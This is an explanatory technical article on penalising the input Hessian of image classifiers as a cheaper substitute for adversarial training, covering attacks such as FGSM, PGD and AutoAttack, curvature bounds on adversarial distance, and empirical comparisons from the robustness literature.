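# Hessian-norm regularisation as a substitute for adversarial training

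## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the input Hessian

Hessian-norm regularisation trains neural networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that the network gets them wrong. The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks every batch of training data and trains the network on the altered inputs, which takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. It also reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, which suggests dropping the attack and adding a penalty on that curvature to the training objective. The penalty is a norm of the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a penalty, called CURE.

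### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and assigns a probability to each class. The loss ℓ(x) is small when the correct class gets a high probability. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ that raises ℓ(x + δ) enough to change the predicted class, while a person would still see the same picture.

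The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value independently by up to 8 units on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ. Most experiments on curvature penalties use the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so the input x has 3,072 entries.

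Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can affect a model's output so much. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Their logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbing the images with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

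Adversarial examples also matter for AI safety beyond image classification. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a learned function that judges actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs is still unsafe if a powerful search optimises against it, since the search may find inputs on which the function is wrong. The essay describes a 2018 exchange between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave such "weird squiggles" in any learned function, while Christiano guessed that adversarial training would work given enough model capacity and data.

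### Adversarial training and the cost of the inner attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big]$$

Here y is the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on that image.

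Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate it with the input gradient g, the derivative of the loss with respect to x. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Goodfellow et al. introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step to x + ε·sign(g). If the loss were linear within the ℓ∞ budget, this step would be the worst possible perturbation and would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

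Real losses are not linear, and projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps. One training update with PGD runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original (the "projection").
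5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights using the loss at the final point.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 with ε = 8, in pixel units. Each step needs a forward and backward pass, and the weight update needs one more, which makes about eight passes where ordinary training needs one. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) describe the total computation as roughly proportional to the number of attack steps.

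Taking fewer attack steps during training saves computation, but it fails without other changes. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Qin and colleagues found that training with one or two PGD steps produced a loss that was extremely non-linear within the budget, whereas four or more steps made it close to linear.

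There is fairly good evidence that PGD with enough steps finds nearly the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended at many different points with nearly the same loss and no outliers. This does not rule out an isolated, much worse point that gradients cannot reach. Danskin's theorem gives some theoretical support for the outer step, because it implies that the weight gradient at the worst perturbed input gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Its assumptions do not strictly hold, since common networks have kinks and attacks only approximate the worst input, but in practice the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

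### The input gradient, the input Hessian and the Taylor expansion

The input Hessian H has the entries

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The input Hessian describes how each entry of the input gradient changes as each pixel value changes. Each CIFAR-10 image has its own Hessian, a symmetric 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with about 9.4 million entries. Its eigenvalues measure curvature. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the slope of the loss changes at a rate of λ per unit of distance. ν denotes the largest eigenvalue.

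A made-up loss with only two inputs shows what a large eigenvalue does. Suppose that near some point x

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + 10\,\delta_1^2 + 0.1\,\delta_2^2$$

The gradient at x is (1, 1), so to first order the loss rises equally fast in both directions. The Hessian is diagonal, with eigenvalues 20 and 0.2. A step of 0.2 raises the loss by 0.6 along the first direction and by 0.204 along the second. If a rise of 0.6 is enough to change the predicted class, the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.2 in the first direction or about 0.57 in the second. For a fixed gradient, higher curvature brings the nearest adversarial example closer to x.

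For a general loss, the second-order Taylor expansion reads

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

FGSM maximises the middle term. A curvature penalty tries to shrink the last term, which is at most ½ν times the squared Euclidean length of δ when ν is positive. That length is not negligible in high dimensions. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so the last term can in principle reach about 1.5ν. The expansion also shows why curvature affects the number of gradient steps an attack needs. If H is close to zero across the whole region, g barely changes within the budget, and one gradient step is nearly as good as twenty. If ν is large, the gradient changes quickly away from x, and the attack has to recompute it along the way.

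A penalty needs a single number for the size of H, and two norms are in use. The Frobenius norm is the root of the sum of the squared entries, which for a symmetric matrix equals the root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The operator norm is the largest stretch that H gives to a unit vector, which here means the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. It equals ν unless the strongest curvature is downward. In the two-input example the norms nearly coincide, at 20.001 and 20. If both eigenvalues were 20, the Frobenius norm would be 28.3 and the operator norm still 20. For a matrix with d rows,

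$$\|H\|_{\mathrm{op}} \le \|H\|_F \le \sqrt{d}\;\|H\|_{\mathrm{op}}$$

so on CIFAR-10 the two can differ by a factor of up to 55. A small Frobenius norm always guarantees a small operator norm. In practice the gap should be well short of the maximum, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few eigenvalues are large.

### Curvature in the weights is something else

Much of the machine-learning literature on Hessians concerns the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights, not its input. This weight Hessian is the one behind sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that finds weights around which the loss is flat and is meant to improve accuracy on new data. The two Hessians are easy to confuse because the formulas look alike. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*,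 write SAM as the same min-max problem as adversarial training, with the perturbation added to the weights instead of the image.

The two Taylor expansions also have the same form, but they differ in which terms matter. Near a minimum, the gradient with respect to the weights is about zero, so curvature is the leading term, as *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) sets out. Training adjusts the weights, not the image, so the input gradient g at a particular image need not be close to zero, and both g and the input Hessian H matter.

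Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, measured both kinds of curvature on the same networks, small classifiers that separate simulated Higgs boson decays from background. For the Higgs class, the largest eigenvalues were:

| Training method | Input Hessian | Weight Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.31 |
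| SAM | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.056 | 0.72 |

Each method flattened the loss in the space it perturbed, but PGD training, which perturbs inputs, more than doubled the curvature in weight space. The networks had only 88,001 parameters, and the team computed only part of each Hessian (five of the forty particles in each input, and the last layer of weights). The sizes of these effects may not carry over to image networks, but the result still shows that flatness in one space does not imply flatness in the other.

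Flat weights bring some robustness. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, SAM raised adversarial accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% and slightly improved clean accuracy. Adversarial training under the same norm reached 57.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness in the weights limits the change in loss only near the input where flatness is measured. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. Their formula for the curvature of cross-entropy helps explain why. It contains the factor p(1 − p) for each class probability p, which goes to zero as the model becomes certain, whether or not it is right. In networks built from piecewise-linear layers, the same factor enters the input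 Hessian, so low curvature at a single point may reflect only the model's confidence.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged inputs. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy under a particular attack at a particular budget, and it is hard to interpret unless both the attack and the budget are stated. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because an attack may fail to find adversarial examples that exist. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

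In other networks the gap between weak and strong attacks is far larger, often because of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. The loss surface may be so convoluted that its gradient does not help the attacker, or the gradient may be missing, random or vanishingly small. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

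Their paper lists several warning signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to gradients beats one with it, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, an attack with an unlimited budget fails, or a larger budget doesn't help. Later authors began to treat these signs as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list does not cover every case of masking, so a defence can pass it and still be weak.

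The usual remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled so that nobody has to tune an attack to each new defence:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is.
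- **Targeted APGD with the DLR loss** replaces cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to exactly zero when a network is very confident. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing a single prediction. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) divides one gap between scores by another, so the constant cancels. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
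- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It still uses gradients, but it has worked on some models with masked ones.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It is a random search with 5,000 queries per image, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes a misclassification. Using several attacks matters because a single one can fail badly. One defence had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second, and another had 79.28% under FAB but 20.44% under Square Attack. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The accuracy of a model from Mądry's group fell from a reported 47.04% to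 44.04%, and two curvature-penalised models each lost less than three points.

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, without claiming that it is the strongest possible attack. It remains the accepted standard. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models, lists each entry's AutoAttack accuracy beside its clean accuracy, and *VanillaBench* (2026) drew 98 CIFAR-10 models from it at the 8/255 budget alone. Figures from outside the leaderboard need closer checking because a full run takes a lot of compute and some authors shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for instance, reports results from three of the attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

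## The link between adversarial training, low curvature and robustness

The idea of penalising curvature came from measuring what adversarial training does to a network's loss surface. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took two ResNet-18s (standard convolutional networks with 18 layers) that had already gone through ordinary training, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cut from street photographs. They fine-tuned each network on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, and compared the input Hessian before and after. Fine-tuning gave a cleaner comparison than adversarial training from scratch, which would have changed other things about the course of training too. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the predicted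 class changes.

### The eigenvalues before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the 3,072 eigenvalues of H for each of 100 random test images and averaged the sorted lists. In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most of the others were close to zero. Adversarial fine-tuning shrank the large ones sharply on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The team plotted the CIFAR-10 values on an axis from −2 to 4 and the SVHN values on one from −0.5 to 1.5, so some of the curvature they measured was downward. Eigenvalues from different papers are often not comparable because they depend on the scale of the pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every second derivative shrinks by a factor of 255², or about 65,000.

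To find the eigenvalues, the team did not write out H. They used Hessian-vector products, which multiply H by a chosen direction z and need only two gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz)-\nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

The exact Hessian-vector product is the limit of the finite difference as h goes to zero, but h was deliberately kept finite because an attacker moves a noticeable distance from x. The curvature at x itself may reflect tiny features of the loss surface that don't affect the loss further out.

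*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of research on adversarial robustness, uses the Hessian's many near-zero eigenvalues to explain why random noise rarely fools a network. A random perturbation of length r spreads over all 3,072 eigenvectors, so the expected value of δᵀHδ is r² times the average eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is 4 and the rest are zero, this is about 0.0013r², whereas an attacker's perturbation of the same length along the one curved direction gives 4r².

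Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (half the usual one):

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Twenty gradient steps did far more damage to the ordinary network than one step did. After fine-tuning, the extra nineteen steps lowered accuracy by only four points. The fine-tuned network is therefore more robust, but simple attacks work on it almost as well as complex ones. The team fine-tuned on DeepFool examples rather than PGD examples, so the network's resistance to PGD did not come only from seeing the same attack in training.

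The change in curvature explains the narrower gap. After a move of δ, the gradient is roughly g + Hδ, so relying on g alone, as FGSM does, works only while Hδ is too small to change many signs. A made-up loss with two inputs shows what goes wrong when Hδ is large:

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \delta_1 + 0.1\,\delta_2 - 20\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

Here the eigenvalues of H are 20 and −20. Suppose the attacker may change each input by up to 0.2. The gradient at x is (1, 0.1), so FGSM raises both inputs by 0.2, and the loss falls by 0.58. PGD with steps of 0.04 also raises both inputs at first, but after one step the gradient is (0.2, −0.7), so PGD begins to lower the second input. After seven steps it reaches the perturbation (0.2, −0.2), where the loss is 0.98 higher than at x. If the coefficient 20 were 0.2 instead, FGSM would raise the loss by 0.212, the most that any allowed perturbation could.

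### Later measurements

More recent work has mostly measured the curvature of the decision boundary, the surface on which the correct class and some other class get equal scores. This curvature is related to the input Hessian of the loss but distinct from it. To compute the boundary curvature, one takes the second derivatives of the difference between the two scores, keeps only the directions along the boundary, and divides by the slope of the difference. Because of this division, scaling down all the scores does not make the boundary flatter.

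In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. They used a smooth activation function, so that exact second derivatives existed, and measured curvature around 50 test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary both near adversarial examples and between pairs of unaltered test images. The difference was larger along the directions in which the boundary was closest than along random directions. The training method affected curvature far more than the architecture did, though the check on a larger network, WideResNet-70, covered only ten images.

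Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated boundary curvature without using gradients, by fitting circles to boundary points that a label-only attack had found. Across five ranges of distance from the image, the average logarithm of the curvature was between 3.24 and 3.44 for an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection with 1,000 classes. For three robust classifiers with the same architecture, it was between 0.17 and 2.36. Seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers also had flatter boundaries than their ordinary counterpart at every distance. Classifiers trained on images with random Gaussian noise had flatter boundaries too, so the association is not limited to adversarial training. The evidence is weaker for Sun's further conclusion that, among robust models, greater robustness goes with lower curvature, since several of the more robust classifiers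 had more curved boundaries than less robust ones.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared an ordinary ImageNet model with two robust ones and found that the adversarially trained model departed least from its linear approximation. Adversarial training did not make the loss flat in the everyday sense, though, because the model's loss and gradient norm still rose significantly along the direction of a five-step PGD attack.

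Research on perceptual straightness, which concerns how networks represent video, uses "curvature" in a different sense. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the angle between successive frame-to-frame changes in a network's internal representation. Adversarially trained image classifiers had lower curvature in this sense than ordinary ones. This result is not evidence about the input Hessian, because the definition does not involve the second derivative of the loss.

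### How curvature limits the distance to an adversarial example

These measurements show that low curvature and robustness occur together. To explain why they might, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked how far an attacker has to move if the loss is quadratic around x. With two classes, the prediction changes when the loss reaches a threshold t, which for cross-entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. The margin c = t − ℓ(x) is how much the attacker has to raise the loss, and δ* is the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that achieves this.

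The lower bound on the length of δ* takes two steps. The first-order term gᵀδ* cannot exceed ‖g‖‖δ*‖, which it reaches when δ* points along the gradient. The second-order term cannot exceed ½ν‖δ*‖², which it reaches when δ* points along the eigenvector u that belongs to the largest eigenvalue ν. Since δ* fools the classifier, the two terms together must come to at least c:

$$c \;\le\; \|g\|\,\|\delta^*\| + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\,\|\delta^*\|^2$$

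Solving this quadratic inequality for the length of δ* gives

$$\|\delta^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

For the upper bound, it is enough to find one perturbation that works. An attacker who moves straight along u, in whichever direction the loss rises, gains |gᵀu| per unit of distance from the slope, plus the full curvature ν. The distance needed along this line has the same form, with |gᵀu| in place of ‖g‖:

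$$\|\delta^*\| \;\le\; \frac{|g^{\top}u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g^{\top}u)^2}}-1\right)$$

The two bounds are equal when g is parallel to u. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine of the angle between g and u averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after. For two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, it would be about 0.02. The following table gives both bounds for a gradient of length 1 and a margin of 1.

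| ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, cosine 0.90 | Upper bound, cosine 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Raising ν from 0 to 4 halves the guaranteed distance, and raising it to 24 halves the distance again. At high curvature the distance is roughly proportional to 1/√ν, so a penalty has to cut a large eigenvalue by a factor of four to double the distance. The bounds are close together in most of the table, even at a cosine of 0.43, so under the quadratic model ν, c and the length of g nearly determine the distance when curvature is substantial.

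Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, which makes the harm from curvature easier to see but is much weaker. With a gradient norm and margin of 1, it falls to zero at ν = 0.5, and it is uninformative at or above that curvature because a distance can't be negative.

The bounds concern Euclidean (ℓ2) length, whereas most experiments limit the change to each pixel value (ℓ∞). Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ∞ makes it much weaker. A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image with ℓ2 length 0.5 may be spread evenly over all 3,072 values, so a guarantee of 0.5 in ℓ2 implies only about 0.009, or 2.3/255, in ℓ∞. The quadratic model is a larger weakness, because it treats the curvature at x as constant all the way to the boundary. A bound that uses the largest curvature anywhere in the region avoids this assumption, but nobody can compute that maximum exactly for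 a large network.

### A straight loss can still be steep

Zero curvature does not make a classifier robust. If ν is 0, the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 10, a perturbation of length 0.1 can fool the classifier. If the margin is still 1 but the gradient has length 1 and ν is 24, the classifier withstands perturbations up to length 0.25, despite the higher curvature. A linear classifier's scores have no curvature, yet Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model for handwritten digits misclassified 99% of perturbed images.

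Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds get worse as the gradient grows. They did not penalise the gradient, however, and they warn that small gradients may give a false sense of security, since the loss can rise steeply a little further away even when the gradient at x is small.

Qin and colleagues answer the objection better. They argue that with cross-entropy, a steep loss normally also has high curvature, so removing the curvature limits the slope too. Their argument depends on where the curvature comes from.

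### The two parts of the input Hessian

A classifier first turns the input x into a list of class scores z, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p, and cross-entropy turns the probabilities into a loss. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, and let y be a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. Applying the chain rule twice splits the input Hessian into two parts:

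$$H = \underbrace{J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k}_{N}$$

The matrix G is the Gauss-Newton part, which is the Hessian the loss would have if the logits were linear in x, so all its curvature comes from the softmax and the logarithm. N contains the curvature of the network itself. Each logit's second derivatives enter N with a weight equal to the error in that class's probability, so N is small wherever the network assigns high probability to the correct class.

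Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions within which every logit is a linear function of x. The second derivatives of the logits are zero inside each region, so N is zero and H equals G. The second derivatives do not exist on the borders between regions, but these borders have zero volume.

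Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* to derive an exact formula for the input Hessian of a ReLU network. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, and at most as many non-zero ones as there are classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. With this formula, finding the eigenvalues and eigenvectors for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card, even though the full matrix would not fit in memory.

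*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) points out that the loss of a ReLU network is not convex in the input, because the slope can jump at the borders between regions. For example, a function that rises with slope 1 up to some point and then falls with slope −1 has a second derivative of zero on both sides of that point, but bends sharply downward at the kink. A Hessian-vector product computed with a finite step h picks up such kinks whenever x and x + hz lie in different regions. This is probably why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured negative eigenvalues, since an exact calculation on a ReLU network would have given none.

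For cross-entropy loss, G equals the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input, which describes how quickly the predicted probabilities change as the input changes. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the operator norm of this matrix as a measure of robustness that requires no attack, and reports that the norm correlates strongly with adversarial vulnerability on CIFAR, ImageNet and medical images.

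### The two-class case

With two classes and a ReLU network, everything in the bounds has a simple formula. Let F be the correct class's logit minus the other one, and p the probability of the correct class. Then

$$\|g\| = (1-p)\,\|\nabla F\|, \qquad \nu = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla F\|^2$$

and the eigenvector u is exactly parallel to g. The lower and upper bounds therefore coincide. Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for many classes: as the number of classes grows and the probability of the predicted class approaches 1, H approaches a matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. This may be part of the reason why g and u were so well aligned in the CIFAR-10 networks, although it does not obviously explain why adversarial fine-tuning brought them closer together.

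The same formulas show how badly the quadratic model can fail. Suppose that F is linear with a gradient of length 100, and that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999. Then the gradient of the loss has length 0.01 and ν is about 1, which both suggest high robustness, and the lower bound is 1.17. But F is only 9.21 at x and falls by 100 per unit of distance towards the decision boundary, so the boundary is just 0.092 away and the supposed lower bound is nearly thirteen times too large. The slope and curvature of the loss both increase rapidly towards the boundary, as the network's confidence drops.

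### How curvature limits the slope

Qin and colleagues' result applies to any number of classes. Take a perturbation δ and let Δz = Jδ be the change it would cause in the logits if they were linear. The Gauss-Newton term then becomes

$$\delta^{\top}G\,\delta = \sum_k p_k\,(\Delta z_k)^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k\,\Delta z_k\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the changes Δz, with each class weighted by its probability. The first-order change in the loss is

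$$g^{\top}\delta = \sum_k p_k\,\Delta z_k - \Delta z_y$$

or the weighted mean of the changes minus the change in the correct class's logit. The variance is a sum of squared distances from the mean, one for each class, and the correct class alone contributes its probability p_y times (gᵀδ)². The other contributions cannot be negative, so

$$(g^{\top}\delta)^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{p_y}\;\delta^{\top}G\,\delta$$

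Qin and colleagues obtain this inequality by factorising the matrix in the middle of G, an equivalent argument that takes more algebra. The inequality rules out the straight, steep loss of the earlier example for most correctly classified inputs of a ReLU network. If the gradient has length 10 and the correct class has a probability of 0.9, the curvature along the gradient is at least 90. If we also count the smallest variance that the other classes must contribute, 1/p_y becomes (1 − p_y)/p_y and the minimum rises to 900. With two classes, this sharper version holds with equality along the gradient.

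Their last step replaces G with something measurable over the whole perturbation region. The linearity gap γ(ε, x) is the largest error that the first-order approximation makes anywhere within the budget. If the loss equals its first-order approximation plus ½δᵀGδ plus a remainder e(δ), then ½δᵀGδ is at most γ(ε, x) + |e(δ)|. Substituting this into the inequality gives

$$|g^{\top}\delta| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\,\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x)+|e(\delta)|\big)}$$

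A small linearity gap therefore limits the first-order rise in the loss as well as the departure from it, provided that several conditions hold.

- The remainder e(δ) has to be small, which means that the Gauss-Newton model must fit the loss well at the distances an attacker travels. Qin and colleagues note that this model often works better than the true second-order expansion over such distances, but that is experience from optimising weights and not a theorem about inputs.
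- The correct class must have a reasonable probability. If p_y is 0.01, the factor 2/p_y is 200 and the bound is of little use.
- The loss function has to be a suitable one. Qin and colleagues prove a similar bound for squared error, and state that none exists for loss functions in general.

Penalising the norm of H also raises a problem that does not affect ReLU networks at ordinary points. In a network with smooth activations, N can be negative in a direction where G is positive. The two may then cancel, leaving H small while G and the slope stay large. Even without cancellation, the bound on the slope shrinks only with the square root of the curvature, so cutting the curvature by a factor of 100 lowers the bound by a factor of 10. Qin and colleagues kept a separate slope term in their training objective because it helped in practice, especially on ImageNet.

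### Downward curvature

The distance bounds depend on the Hessian only through ν, its largest eigenvalue. They omit negative eigenvalues because a loss that curves downward rises more slowly than its linear approximation, which makes the attacker's task harder. A Frobenius penalty squares every eigenvalue, so it penalises −4 as much as 4. With a gradient and margin of 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 if the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue is 4, and 1 if it is −4. Both Hessians have a Frobenius norm and an operator norm of 4.

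If only the bounds matter, part of the penalty is therefore wasted. There are still two reasons to reduce downward curvature. It makes gradient attacks overshoot, as in the example where FGSM lowered the loss by 0.58, so it can make a network look more robust than it is. Curvature also varies, and a surface that bends down strongly at x may bend up strongly nearby. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network has no negative eigenvalues, so the penalty acts on downward curvature only with smooth activations or with finite differences that cross kinks.

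### Cause or by-product

Adversarial training lowers both curvature and vulnerability, but the lower curvature may not be what makes the model robust. If the training succeeds, the loss stays small throughout the region around x, so it cannot rise steeply or bend strongly upward across that region. Any method that made the model robust would therefore flatten the loss to some extent.

Another possibility is that adversarial training mainly reduces the slope, and curvature falls as a consequence. G contains the logit derivatives J twice, so halving J everywhere would divide G by four if the probabilities stayed the same. To separate these effects, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues divided the Hessian norm by the gradient norm at each test image in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022). They also built networks designed to have low curvature, using activation functions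 with a training penalty on their curvature and layers that cannot amplify their input by much. The table below gives their results for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Clean accuracy was between 76% and 78% in every case. The last column gives accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Average ratio | Accuracy under attack |
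|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% |

Adversarial training lowered the gradient norm by a factor of about 2.5 and the Hessian norm by a factor of 12. The ratio of Hessian norm to gradient norm fell by a factor of four, so the network became more linear as well as less steep.

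The low-curvature network is the most direct test of whether low curvature alone is enough for robustness. Its Hessian norm was less than a fifth of the ordinary network's, its gradient norm was slightly higher, and its accuracy under attack improved by only two points. This is consistent with the inequality of Qin and colleagues. At a true-class probability of one half, even the sharper version allows a slope of up to √1,144, or about 34, when the Gauss-Newton curvature is 1,144. The result is harder to reconcile with the distance bounds. With the average norms and a margin of 1, the lower bound is 0.015 for the ordinary network and 0.027 for the low-curvature one, a large relative improvement, yet accuracy under attack barely changed. Averages over images are a crude input for a bound on single images, but the result suggests that much of the curvature at x was too local to affect an attacker.

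Reducing curvature made more difference once the gradient norm was already penalised. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty cut the Hessian norm by a factor of five and left the gradient norm slightly higher. Accuracy under attack rose by 2.3 points at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2. The larger gain at the larger budget fits the Taylor expansion, in which the second-order term grows with the square of the perturbation size. Srinivas and colleagues report these figures only for budgets up to 0.2, so curvature may well matter more at the larger budgets that most robustness experiments use. They also tested only with PGD, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

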